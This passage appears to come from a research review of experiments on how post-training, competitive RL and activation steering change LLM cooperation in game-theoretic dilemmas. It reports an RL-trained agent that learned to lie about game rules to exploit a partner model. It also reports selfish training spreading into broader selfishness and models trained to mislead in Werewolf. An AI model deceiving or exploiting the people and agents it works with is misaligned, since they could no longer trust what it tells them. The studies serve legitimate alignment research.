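Assistant training raised cooperation by 16 points. Comparing only the full arm with the untouched base would instead show a 29-point drop, because the base model reached 95 percent cooperation by picking the first option whatever it was. The three single-ingredient effects add up to 13 points instead of 16. The totals can differ because the mix has other ingredients and because ingredients can reinforce or replace each other.

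Real base models do behave like the invented one. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the *Coopshift* team) reports that the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B each picked the first option on opinion-survey questions at least 94.9 percent of the time. The researchers left these answers out of their analysis and began every training sequence with SFT, which taught the models to reply with an option number.

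The format examples should have correct answers, spread evenly over the labels and positions. Random answers would also teach the format, but they would teach the model to ignore the content of the question.

The placebo text should not come from a chat model, because training on a model's answers can pass on its preferences even when the topic is unrelated. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of Llama models to express opposing opinions, so that their scores for siding with one group on survey questions differed by 63 points on average. They then trained smaller models only on the Llama models' answers to commonsense, general-knowledge and math questions. The smaller models' survey scores differed in the same direction, by 1.5 to 5.6 points on average. The effect is small, but a placebo written by a very cooperative chat model could hide part of the difference the researcher wants to measure.

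### Keeping the arms comparable

The researcher first has to find the ingredient in the data. Keyword searches miss many examples, so it helps to have a language model label the whole dataset and check samples of the removed and kept examples by hand. Even a few missed examples can matter. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 with public training data. Only 220 of its roughly 940,000 SFT prompts teach the model who made it, yet it sometimes claims that other companies' models come from its developer, Ai2. If a filter catches 80 percent of 1,000 fairness examples, the 200 that remain could still teach the model something about fairness.

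Replacing 10,000 removed examples with 10,000 others can still change the amount of training. If the removed dialogues average 600 response tokens and the replacements average 150, the model trains on 4.5 million fewer response tokens. The replacements should therefore be similar in length to the removed ones, so that the numbers of tokens and training steps both match. The batch size and learning-rate schedule should also be the same in every arm.

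Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, which makes dozens of runs affordable. Liu and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The overall trend was the same, but the effect was stronger on average with full fine-tuning. It makes sense to search for effects with LoRA and repeat the most important contrast with full fine-tuning.

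Two runs on the same data also differ by chance, because the random seed sets things such as the order of the examples and the starting values of the added weights. In the value-preference study, the typical standard deviation across three seeds was between 1.2 and 7.6 points, depending on the model and the training sequence. With a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs that differ only in seed would score at least 5 points apart about half the time. Each arm needs several seeds, because playing more games with the same two checkpoints gives a more precise measurement of those checkpoints but doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

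A dose series, in which models are trained with none, a quarter, half and all of an ingredient, shows whether the ingredient's effect is gradual, which it often isn't. When Liu and colleagues raised the share of Democratic answers in Llama's SFT data from 40 to 60 percent, the share of the model's answers that sided with Democrats rose from 26 to 72 percent. Removing half of a plentiful ingredient might therefore have almost no effect, while removing a little more could have a large one.

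The last check is whether fine-tuning changed the model's general capability. In the same study, SFT on survey answers lowered Llama's average score from 66.8 to 61.7 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 49.7 to 39.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. These scores varied little with the mix of opinions, so comparisons between mixes are fair, but comparisons with the base model also reflect a loss of arithmetic skill. Poor arithmetic alone could change how often a model cooperates in a game, so all arms should take the same general tests and answer the same comprehension questions about the payoffs.

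### Crossing opinion mixes with training order

The value-preference study comes closest to a full experimental design for post-training. Liu and colleagues chose survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups disagree. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have a high-school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They used half of the questions for training, each rewritten in 25 ways, and kept the other half for testing.

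They then made 11 versions of the training data, in which between 0 and 100 percent of the examples favored one group's answer. The prompts and the number of examples stayed the same, and only the favored answers changed. SFT trained the model to imitate the favored answer, DPO trained it to prefer that answer to the other one in the pair, and GRPO rewarded it for giving that answer.

The main measure is an agreement score. It counts the questions on which the model gives one group's majority answer and divides them by all the questions on which it gives either group's. If 70 percent of the examples favor Democrats and the agreement score is 85 percent, training has amplified the imbalance by 15 points. The table shows the average amplification over the three models and three pairs of groups. All stages before the last one used balanced data:

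| Training sequence | Questions used in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions from the training data, every sequence exaggerated the imbalance on average. On other questions, the models still leaned toward the favored group, but by less than the data did. The exaggeration also largely disappeared when the researchers trained and tested the models with written reasoning before each answer.

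Part of the amplification comes from counting only the model's most likely answer. A model that perfectly learned a 70–30 split would still rank the more common answer first on most questions. When Liu and colleagues used all the answer probabilities instead, the amplification shrank, most of all after SFT, but some remained on average. A study of cooperation should record probabilities as well as choices.

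The last two rows of the table confound the effect of order with the choice of algorithm. The algorithm that came last was also the only one that received unbalanced data, so the gap between 4.4 and 12.9 points may mostly reflect a difference between GRPO and DPO.

A more serious problem is that the models partly learned option numbers instead of opinions. The training examples always listed the options in the same order. When the researchers reversed that order at test time but still numbered the options from 1 upward, the effect of the training mix changed direction in most cases. An ablation that trains on games has to vary the labels and the order of the options. Otherwise, the model may learn to say "1", and researchers may mistake that for cooperation.

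### What persisted through later training

Liu and colleagues also varied the data in the earlier stages to see whether later training could undo a preference. They trained 11 SFT checkpoints of Llama on the party questions, whose agreement scores ranged from 0 to 99 percent, then trained each checkpoint further on every mix.

A second round of SFT brought all 11 starting checkpoints back to equal agreement when the new data were roughly balanced. DPO on balanced data left the checkpoints close to where they had started, and those with strong preferences needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach equal agreement. When training included both DPO and GRPO, often no data mix could restore equal agreement. With DPO before GRPO, this was true of 4 of the 11 starting checkpoints in Llama, 5 in Qwen3 and 8 in OLMo-2. With GRPO first, the counts were 3, 7 and 0.

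GRPO has little to reinforce if all the answers it samples for a prompt choose the same option. After SFT on purely Republican answers, Llama still leaned Republican even when GRPO rewarded only Democratic answers. The same could happen with cooperation. If an SFT checkpoint almost never cooperates, GRPO has almost no cooperative answers to reward, and the experiment would seem to show that rewarding cooperation has no effect.

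To test how stable the learned preferences were, the researchers used 297 Llama-3.1-8B checkpoints trained on the party questions. All of them started from one of three SFT checkpoints, trained on all-Republican, balanced or all-Democratic answers. A second stage of SFT, DPO or GRPO with one of the 11 mixes produced 99 checkpoints (3 × 3 × 11). The other 198 had three stages, with DPO and GRPO in either order after the initial SFT, one of three mixes in the second stage and one of 11 in the last (3 × 2 × 3 × 11).

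They then tried to push each checkpoint toward the other party's answers and counted how many of its answers flipped. The next table covers the two-stage checkpoints that ended up favoring Democratic answers, grouped by their preference after the first stage:

| Attempt to change the answer | Democratic at first (20 checkpoints) | Neutral at first (15) | Republican at first (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
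| Mention or endorse the opposing answer in the prompt | 2% | 9% | 1% |
| Order the model to give the opposing answer | 14% | 39% | 2% |
| Steer activations toward the opposing answer | 8% | 30% | 5% |
| Undo half of the last stage's change to the weights | 1% | 13% | 59% |
| Fine-tune on 40 opposing examples | 26% | 29% | 37% |

Checkpoints with the same final leaning reacted very differently to interventions depending on their training history. Prompts had the least effect on checkpoints that had switched sides and the most on those that began neutral. But weakening the last stage of training brought back more than half of the original answers in the checkpoints that had switched sides. The pattern also held in Qwen3 and OLMo-2, except for activation steering.

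The groups are not perfectly matched, since "favoring Democratic answers" covers any agreement score above 60 percent, and none of the eight checkpoints that switched sides had GRPO as its second stage. Still, the result is a good reason to measure more than the cooperation rate. Two arms that cooperate equally often may behave differently when prompted to defect or after further training that rewards something else.

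### Comparing SFT and DPO fairly

The second round of SFT and the round of DPO started from the same checkpoints and used the same prompts and number of examples, but they differed in more than the algorithm. The learning rate was 0.0002 for SFT and 0.000005 for DPO, a fortyfold difference, so SFT may have overwritten old preferences more easily partly because it took larger steps. Each DPO example also contained both answers, while an SFT example contained only one.

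Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, matched the training settings more closely. They applied SFT and DPO to the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with the same LoRA setup and a learning rate of 0.0001. Because the model was already instruction-tuned, their setup compares ways of adjusting an assistant rather than creating one. Equal learning rates also don't guarantee equally strong training, because the two algorithms optimize different things.

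Their way of measuring side effects helps with this problem. They ask a model to judge actions in written scenarios and turn the judgments into scores for ten basic values, such as security and power. The training targets one value, and the side effect on another is

(average change in the other value) / |change in the target value|

Suppose training is meant to raise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but also changes the share of money that trustees return in a trust game. DPO raises cooperation by 10 points and the share returned by 5, while SFT raises them by 4 and 3. The ratio of side effect to intended effect is 0.5 for DPO and 0.75 for SFT, so SFT has the larger side effect per point of intended change, although its total side effect is smaller. The ratio is unstable when the intended effect is small, so it needs an uncertainty interval and should be used only when the intended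 effect exceeds a set minimum.

Chen and Shen also measure coupling, which is how strongly changes in different values go together across scenarios. When they steered models with two examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini gained about equally on security (0.08 and 0.07), but coupling was 0.11 in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.15 in GPT-4o-mini. Coupling stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 in all their prompting results, so the differences are modest. Still, an ablation that aims to change cooperation should also measure honesty, refusals and willingness to punish, because a change in cooperation may be part of a wider shift.

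### Tracing a habit to part of the data

Both studies vary factors chosen in advance. Murray and colleagues instead started from odd behavior in Tülu 3 and looked for its source in the SFT data. Their tool has a language model list ten features of each training prompt and ten of each response. Given an odd answer, the tool finds the 1,000 training responses that most closely match the odd feature and counts the prompt features that occur with them.

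Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in reply to formally worded questions that had nothing to do with programming. Of the 1,000 closest matches, 831 came from prompts with very formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, and 85 percent of those uses were in a single coding dataset.

A match between a model's habit and its training data is only a correlation, so researchers tested some habits by retraining. Tülu 3 wrongly denied the true premises of questions such as "When did Benjamin Franklin invent the lightning rod?" About 250 of its training examples asked the same kind of question about a false claim, such as James Watt inventing the airplane, and gave an answer correcting it. Removing those examples, or adding similar questions about true inventions with helpful answers, made the false denials less common. The retrained models still rejected more than 90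 percent of the false claims.

Another test removed a single phrase from training examples, which is a better control than deleting the examples. The phrase, "I hope it is correct", ended the answer to a two-part problem in more than 100,000 of Tülu 3's math examples. The researchers varied how many of these examples a model was trained on, and also trained models on copies without the phrase. Models trained without the phrase never used it, even though they were trained on the same problems. A researcher could treat helpfulness dialogues in the same way, by rewriting the answers in a neutral tone but keeping their facts and length. The two training sets would then differ in tone but not in factual content.

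Some of these habits may matter less in long games than in single questions. When Murray and colleagues put other exchanges before a question about an invention, the false denials became less frequent, even if those exchanges were examples of the same habit. An ingredient that changes one-shot cooperation may therefore have less effect once the prompt contains forty rounds of play.

### When removing an ingredient misleads

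Helpfulness dialogues teach a model to be considerate, but they also teach it to follow a conversation over many turns, which it needs to do to read the record of a repeated game. If cooperation falls when these dialogues are removed, the model may have become less considerate, or it may only have become worse at tracking what its partner did. Rewritten dialogues help separate these explanations. An extra arm that replaces a random part of the mix, of the same size, with neutral text also helps, because it shows how much any loss of that size would matter.

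Datasets can also substitute for one another. Suppose cooperation is 66 percent with the full mix, 65 percent without helpfulness dialogues, 64 percent without fairness examples and 48 percent without either. Removing only one dataset makes it look unimportant, but together they account for 18 points, which only a run without both can reveal. Murray and colleagues found that datasets do affect each other. The roughly 250 examples about inventions belong to a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users, and leaving out the whole set lowered the rate of false denials overall.

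An ablation of SFT data also doesn't show how later training stages change the result. In Tülu 3, DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits from SFT and weakened others, with no clear pattern, though the habits generally didn't disappear. Applying the same DPO stage to the model trained on all the SFT data and to the most interesting model trained on reduced data would show whether the difference between them remains.

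Results from small models may not hold for large ones. The 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3 were trained on the same SFT data. Murray and colleagues tested three habits and found them in all three sizes, most consistently in the smallest. That is encouraging for anyone who can only afford small models, but the habits were simple, such as giving short answers in Malay. Cooperation may depend more on size, since a larger model is better at working out how much it would gain by defecting.

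### A worked design for cooperation

These experiments measured survey answers, value judgments and verbal habits, and none had models play games. No published ablation seems to have removed helpfulness dialogues, refusals or fairness examples from assistant training and then measured cooperation in social dilemmas. *The Memory Curse* comes close by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, but it added examples rather than removing them and had no matched control run.

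Such an experiment is within reach of a university group. It could use Llama-3.1-8B as the base model and 100,000 examples from Tülu 3's public SFT data. With eight seeds for each of the six trained arms, there are 48 fine-tuning runs, and the untouched base makes 49 checkpoints. Each checkpoint takes two tests:

| Test | Conditions | Amount per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | 4 games × 4 payoff settings × 4 fixed histories × 2 label assignments × 2 option orders | 256 prompts |
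| Live play against one fixed chat model | 3 social dilemmas × 2 lengths of visible history × 20 games of 50 rounds | 120 games |

The three dilemmas are the prisoner's dilemma, the public-goods game and the common-pool resource game. The single decisions also include Battle of the Sexes, as a check on general competence. The fixed histories show no past play, full cooperation, full defection or a mixture. The totals are 12,544 single decisions and 5,880 live games.

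The primary outcome is the average probability of cooperating in the single decisions of the three dilemmas, and the main tests compare the full arm with each of the three reduced arms. If runs within an arm have a standard deviation of 5 points, each difference has a standard error of 5 × √(2/8) = 2.5 points with eight seeds per arm. With a correction for three comparisons, the experiment would detect a true 10-point effect about 88 percent of the time, but a 5-point effect only about a quarter of the time. Detecting the smaller effect as reliably would take around 30 seeds per arm.

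The results would also help decide among the three accounts of post-training. If assistant training creates cooperation, the full arm should cooperate more than the format-only placebo arm, and if it restrains a tendency from pretraining, the full arm should cooperate less. If post-training mainly changes how the model interprets the prompt, the largest change should be between the base model and the placebo arm, with little difference between the placebo and full arms. That last pattern would still leave some doubt, because a few thousand factual questions teach a model to answer in the right form but may not teach it to treat a game's rules as instructions.

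## Training on competitive objectives

Competitive training starts with an assistant-trained model and rewards it for private gain or for winning, rather than removing part of its assistant training as a fine-tuning ablation does. The main aim is to find out whether this reward changes the model's social behavior. If it does, the experimenter also needs to know how far the change spreads beyond the training game and whether the earlier assistant training slows or limits it.

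### Own payoff, relative payoff and winning

"Selfish" or "competitive" training can mean rewarding a player's own payoff, that payoff minus the opponent's, or only a win. The table shows one round of the prisoner's dilemma scored in each way, with a win counted as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. The last column shows the joint payoff, a common cooperative reward.

| Outcome | Own payoff | Relative payoff | Win or loss | Joint payoff |
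|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the player defects | 5 | +5 | +1 | 5 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the partner defects | 0 | −5 | −1 | 5 |

A player trained on its own payoff prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but under relative payoff or winning the two outcomes are equally good, so a lasting partnership has no value. Relative payoff and winning rank the outcomes of a single round identically, but they rank the outcomes of longer games differently. Against a partner who always cooperates, a player who defects once in ten rounds wins by 32 to 27, and a player who defects every time wins by 50 to 0. Both players win, but the relative payoff is 5 in the first case and 50 in the second.

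Scoring the prisoner's dilemma by relative payoff makes it zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. Games such as chess are zero-sum to begin with and offer no mutual gain, so a model that learns to win at them hasn't given up any cooperation.

The behavior that training favors depends as much on the partner as on the reward. Constant defection earns the player the most against a partner who always cooperates. But over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a script that cooperates first and then copies the player's last move, constant cooperation earns 30 points and constant defection earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14.

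### Training on a player's own payoff

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to train a model to maximize its own payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect. They then gave it a narcissism questionnaire, the Dictator Game and a test of Social Value Orientation (how much weight a person gives to someone else's payoff). It was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before this training.

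The result fits a broader pattern that Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Many aspects of the mechanism remain unresolved. But separating the effect of the selfish reward from the effects of reinforcement learning in general requires a matched run with a neutral reward, as well as a comparison with the model before training.

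Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that had already been post-trained. The models played ten-round games against themselves, and each player was rewarded for its own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, they called the actions A and B and did not name the game. They also used two games about dividing goods, one of which, Trust-and-Split, lets players send messages.

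In each round of Trust-and-Split, both players receive a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages and then claim coins at the same time. If both claim all ten, they get five each, worth 50 and 5, an average of 27.5 per player. If the player with the losing hand claims none and the other claims all ten, the coins are worth 100, an average of 50 per player. Hands change every round, so over time both players gain by giving the coins to whoever values them more.

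In all three games, every model ended at the payoff agents get when they always act greedily. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started above that level and gradually fell to it. In the dividing games, the Qwen models briefly rose above it before falling back, but the Llama and Gemma models started low and never rose above it, so they had little cooperation to lose in training. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but still claimed every coin.

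Standard reinforcement learning treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. It reinforces a defection that increases immediate reward and does not account for the partner, who is also learning and will soon defect more often. Rewarding joint payoff avoids this problem but produces agents that are easy to exploit. In Trust-and-Split, Qwen2.5-7B agents trained on joint payoff averaged 49.9 with each other but only 17.5 against agents trained on their own payoff, which got 50.6.

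Changing the training partner also changed what an agent learned from the same reward. When Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the agent began to exploit the larger model after about 50 training steps. It sometimes said that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, accepted this and claimed fewer coins. The agent seems to have learned to lie because this partner believed the lies.

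### Advantage Alignment

The remedy that Piche and colleagues tested keeps each player's own payoff as the reward but changes how training assigns credit. Advantage Alignment, an algorithm first built for small neural networks, uses a quantity called the advantage. This is how much better a player does from a given round onward than the average of comparable games. If *A*(*t*) is the player's advantage in round *t* and *B*(*t*) is the partner's, the credit for the player's action is

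*A*(*t*) + *w* × γ × *B*(*t*) × [γ*A*(*t* − 1) + γ²*A*(*t* − 2) + …]

The weight *w* sets the strength of the extra term, and γ, which is just below 1, makes older rounds count less. The value in brackets measures how well the player has been doing. The extra term favors actions that help the partner when this value is positive and actions that hurt the partner when it is negative.

Suppose *w* is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, and that cooperating now costs the player 1 (*A* = −1) and helps the partner by 1 (*B* = 1). If the player's last two advantages were +2 and +1, starting with the most recent, the bracket is 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.61. The credit for cooperating is then −1 + 0.45 × 2.61 = +0.17, so training reinforces it. If they were −2 and −1, the credit is −2.17, so training discourages it. Over many games, these updates teach the player to reciprocate.

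Qwen2.5-7B agents trained with Advantage Alignment mostly cooperated with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Against a constant defector, they lost the first round and then defected. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 41.6 with each other and lost only slightly to greedy agents, scoring 26.2 to the greedy agents' 30.0. They took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, scoring 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. A new agent trained on its own payoff against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because exploiting that partner didn't increase its payoff.

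Removing the extra term lowered the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 2.96 to 1.00, the payoff of constant defection. Two other parts of the method mattered in the dividing games. The agents played about half of their training games against saved earlier versions of themselves, and without these opponents they became greedy in the game without messages. The researchers also compared each game only with others that had the same random draws, and without this matching, learning stalled in Trust-and-Split.

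The method is not yet reliable. In each dividing game, two of eight runs turned greedy, and all three runs with Olmo 3 7B broke down into malformed text. The method also needs the partner's advantages during training, though not afterward. Still, the successful runs show that rewarding an agent for its own payoff doesn't have to make it defect. An experimenter who compares two starting models therefore has to use the same learning algorithm for both.

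### Undoing a selfish strategy with moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tested whether training with a new reward could reverse the effects of selfish training. They used Gemma2-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, and a prisoner's dilemma in which exploiting the partner scores 4 points instead of the usual 5. Given one past round, the model chose between "action1" (cooperate) and "action2" (defect), usually against a tit-for-tat opponent. They ran each type of training five times.

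| Reward | Rule | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Own payoff | To defect almost always |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0 | To cooperate in general, and almost never to defect against a cooperator |
| Utilitarian | Sum of both payoffs | Mutual cooperation |
| Game plus deontological | Own payoff, minus 3 for the same violation | To mix cooperation and defection while rarely breaking the rule |

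Training on the game reward led to defection even though constant cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 3 per round, while constant defection earns 4 once and then 1 per round. Each answer was rewarded only with that round's payoff, so tit-for-tat's retaliation a round later may not have counted against the defection that caused it. Training on the total payoff over the whole game could lead to cooperation instead, with the same payoffs and the same partner.

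In the reversal test, Tennant and colleagues trained models on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on one of the purely moral rewards for another 500. Cooperation recovered, but not to the level of models that had received the moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. The retrained models had only half as much moral training, which could explain the gap, so the result doesn't show that the selfish strategy was hard to remove. It would be fairer to compare them with the purely moral runs at episode 500. In later tests on other games, the retrained models behaved much like the purely moral ones.

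The study also has no good measure of how cooperative Gemma was before training, because the untuned model often failed to give a valid label on the training prompt. All the training runs included a penalty of 6 for invalid answers, so they taught the answer format as well as a strategy. A run with only that penalty would provide a baseline.

### Rewarding wins in hidden-role games

In social deduction games such as Werewolf and Avalon, one team hides among the other, and players talk and vote to find or protect the hidden members. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first trained a single player with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. Learning was unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended near 0.38, and in Avalon it rose from 0.23 to 0.39.

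A win depends on many statements and votes, most of them by other players, so the reward is weak evidence of whether any one choice was good. When the trained player's role in Avalon was fixed, only the Assassin improved steadily. After its team loses the missions, the Assassin can still win by identifying which player is Merlin, so its reward depends largely on that one inference.

Rewards for narrower skills worked better. Training on identifying hidden teams in Avalon raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from about 55 to 78 percent. In another task, a player on the werewolves' side chose an innocent player and had to persuade the others to vote against them. Training raised the success rate by 28.7 percent for DeepSeek-7B but by only 2.1 percent for Qwen3-4B.

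The researchers then trained one model to play every role on a side, and rewarded it for reading other players correctly and influencing votes, not for winning. In six-player Werewolf, its win rate still rose from about 25 percent to nearly 100 percent. In nine-player games, the trained villagers won 72 to 96 percent of games against nine different models playing the wolves. The agents' instructions to state their suspicions and plan their influence may account for some of this success. In a separate Werewolf test, those instructions raised win rates by 3 to 13 percentage points without any training.

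These experiments measure skill at the games, not selfishness. A player who misdirects a vote is doing what the role requires, and the villagers have to cooperate with each other to win. Zhang and colleagues show that models can learn to persuade and mislead from a suitable reward. Finding out whether the models also become less cooperative would require testing them on social dilemmas outside the training games.

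### Why lost cooperation does not reveal its origin

How easily training removes a habit is weak evidence about where the habit came from. A strong enough reward for defection would probably make a model defect whether its cooperation came from pretraining text, SFT examples or preference training. So even if a few hundred updates can turn a cooperative assistant into a defector, its cooperation may not have been a shallow effect of post-training.

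If a model kept cooperating under a competitive reward, the result would be just as ambiguous. Its assistant training might explain the cooperation, but so might a learning rate that was too low or too strong a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The studies by Piche, Tennant, Zhang and their colleagues all started from post-trained models. The "base" models in the Tennant and Zhang studies are instruction-tuned or chat models that the researchers had not yet trained further. These experiments can therefore show that assistant training did not prevent a change, but not whether it slowed the change or made it smaller. Measuring that requires running the same training on a true base model as well.

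### Crossing the starting point with the reward

The full design has six arms. The experimenter takes a base model and an assistant trained from it, and gives copies of each a competitive, a cooperative or a neutral reward. These cooperation rates are invented:

| Starting point | Neutral reward | Competitive reward | Cooperative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55% | 15% | 85% |
| Assistant | 75% | 50% | 92% |

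Relative payoff is a good competitive reward because it gives no credit for mutual cooperation, and joint payoff is a good cooperative reward. The neutral reward can be given for correct answers to factual questions about the same payoff tables, such as which of two outcomes has the larger total. This gives the model practice with the tables and the answer format without favoring either player. It is better than giving every answer the same reward, which would produce no learning from the reward under GRPO because no answer would beat its group's average.

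Both starting models should first get the same short training on the answer format, so that the base model doesn't spend its early updates learning to give a valid answer. After that, everything except the starting point and the reward should match:

- Updates: the same amount of training, including the number of answers sampled per step.
- Reward scale: relative payoff runs from −5 to +5 and joint payoff from 2 to 6, so without rescaling the competitive arm would get larger updates under some algorithms.
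- Partner: one fixed mixture of scripts, such as tit-for-tat and random play, instead of self-play.
- Penalty: the same strength of penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Each arm also needs several seeds, as in any fine-tuning ablation. The interaction contrast for resistance is

(assistant, competitive − assistant, neutral) − (base, competitive − base, neutral)

In the example, this is (50 − 75) − (15 − 55) = −25 − (−40) = +15 pp. The competitive reward lowered cooperation by 15 points less in the assistant than in the base model.

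The cooperative arms help to show whether the assistant was resisting competition or just resisting change. The cooperative reward raised cooperation by 17 points in the assistant and 30 in the base model, but the assistant started closer to 100 percent and so had less room to rise. In log-odds, the increases were nearly the same, at 1.3 for the assistant and 1.5 for the base model. The competitive reward lowered the log-odds of cooperation by 1.1 in the assistant and 1.9 in the base model. The assistant in this example therefore resisted the competitive reward in particular.

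Even a clear contrast could come from sharpening, because GRPO has little to reinforce when an assistant's sampled answers are nearly all the same. The experimenter should record how often the sampled answers to one prompt include both actions. If the assistant's answers are much less varied at the start, the comparison is worth repeating with a higher sampling temperature or a smaller gap between the two starting rates.

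If training continues until both models always defect, their final defection rates will be the same even if the assistant took ten times as long to get there. Saving a checkpoint every 50 updates and testing each one would reveal the delay. The experimenter can also then switch both models to the cooperative reward and compare how quickly they start cooperating again.

### Testing how far the change spreads

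The first step is to rule out that the model has only learned to repeat a label. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training, the selfishly trained model appeared very moral because it kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperation. New labels did not fully solve the problem. When they reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfish models chose cooperation about as often as they had chosen defection before. The models had apparently learned to choose a position in the table, which is another reason to vary labels and positions during training.

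New games are most useful for telling a goal from a habit if a selfish player would have to change its action. Tennant and colleagues tested their models against a random partner in four other games. In their version of Battle of the Sexes, the action labeled as cooperation earned 1.5 points on average and the other earned 1, so a selfish player should have cooperated. But each model's choices were generally similar across the games, which suggests a habit more than a goal. The model with the utilitarian reward cooperated even in a game where mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point and mutual defection gave each 4, so it had learned to cooperate rather than to maximize the total.

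A transfer game must also be sensitive enough to show a change in behavior. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking 75 percent of a resource. Most models made about the same choices whether passing to the end gave both players half of the resource or nothing. If a model ignores that difference before training, finding no change afterward is poor evidence that the training didn't transfer.

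Testing the trained model with new partners can show whether it has learned to exploit others or to defect against everyone. A model that has learned to exploit should defect against a partner that always cooperates but cooperate with one that reliably retaliates, while a model with a fixed habit of defecting will defect against both. The partners should include scripted players and at least one language model from outside the training runs, and the experimenter should record the partners' payoffs as well as the trained model's.

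When Tennant and colleagues described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table, their models behaved almost as before. In a story without points, about two flatmates who each hope the other will clean, the choices were closer to random but still favored the trained behavior. The selfish model also defected against a cooperator more often than chance when the prompt mentioned only a game, two labels and the partner's last move. In that prompt, though, "defect" only meant the higher-numbered label, so this could be another habit, such as favoring that label.

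Tasks without payoffs or fixed options avoid that problem. The experimenter could ask the model to divide credit for a joint project, advise someone whose colleague needs help, or draft a reply to a competitor who has made a costly mistake. Judges can then rate how considerate each answer is without knowing which arm produced it. The Dictator Game that Jiao and colleagues used has payoffs, but the player can answer with an amount instead of a label. If the competitive arm gives away less than the neutral arm and also writes less considerate advice, a learned label can't explain both differences.

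## Steering activations toward or away from the assistant persona

Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes as it runs. Unlike competitive training, it doesn't change the model's weights, and it also leaves the prompt unchanged. If a chat model cooperates because it is playing the assistant, steering it toward that persona should raise its cooperation rate, and steering it away should lower the rate.

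For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. This list is a vector, and many traits seem to correspond roughly to particular directions. Researchers have changed how often models flatter users or refuse requests by adding a vector along the matching direction to the residual stream or by removing the stream's component along that direction.

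### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction of the assistant persona in three instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They built it in six steps:

1. With the help of another language model, they listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each.
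2. They asked every role the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. Five prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role.
3. They collected another 1,200 answers from the model's default persona, with either no system prompt or one that told the model to answer as itself.
4. A judge model sorted the role answers by whether the model fully played the character, kept calling itself an AI, or didn't take on the role.
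5. For each role with at least ten fully played answers, they averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in those answers.
6. They averaged the resulting role vectors and subtracted this average from the default persona's average.

The Assistant Axis is *v* = *m*(default) − mean of *m*(role). Each layer has its own axis, and the steering tests used a layer near the middle of the model.

To check that this direction matters to the model, the researchers also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differed most. At one end they found bards, ghosts and tricksters, and at the other evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was almost at the end of the range, only 3 percent of the way in. The Assistant Axis pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer in all three models. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors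 with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.)

Steering adds a scaled copy of the axis at every token:

*h*(steered) = *h* + α × *n* × *v*/|*v*|

Here *h* is the residual stream at the chosen layer, *n* is its average length on ordinary chat text, and |*v*| is the length of *v*. If *n* is 200 and α is 0.1, the added vector has length 20. A positive α steers the model toward the assistant persona, and a negative α steers it away.

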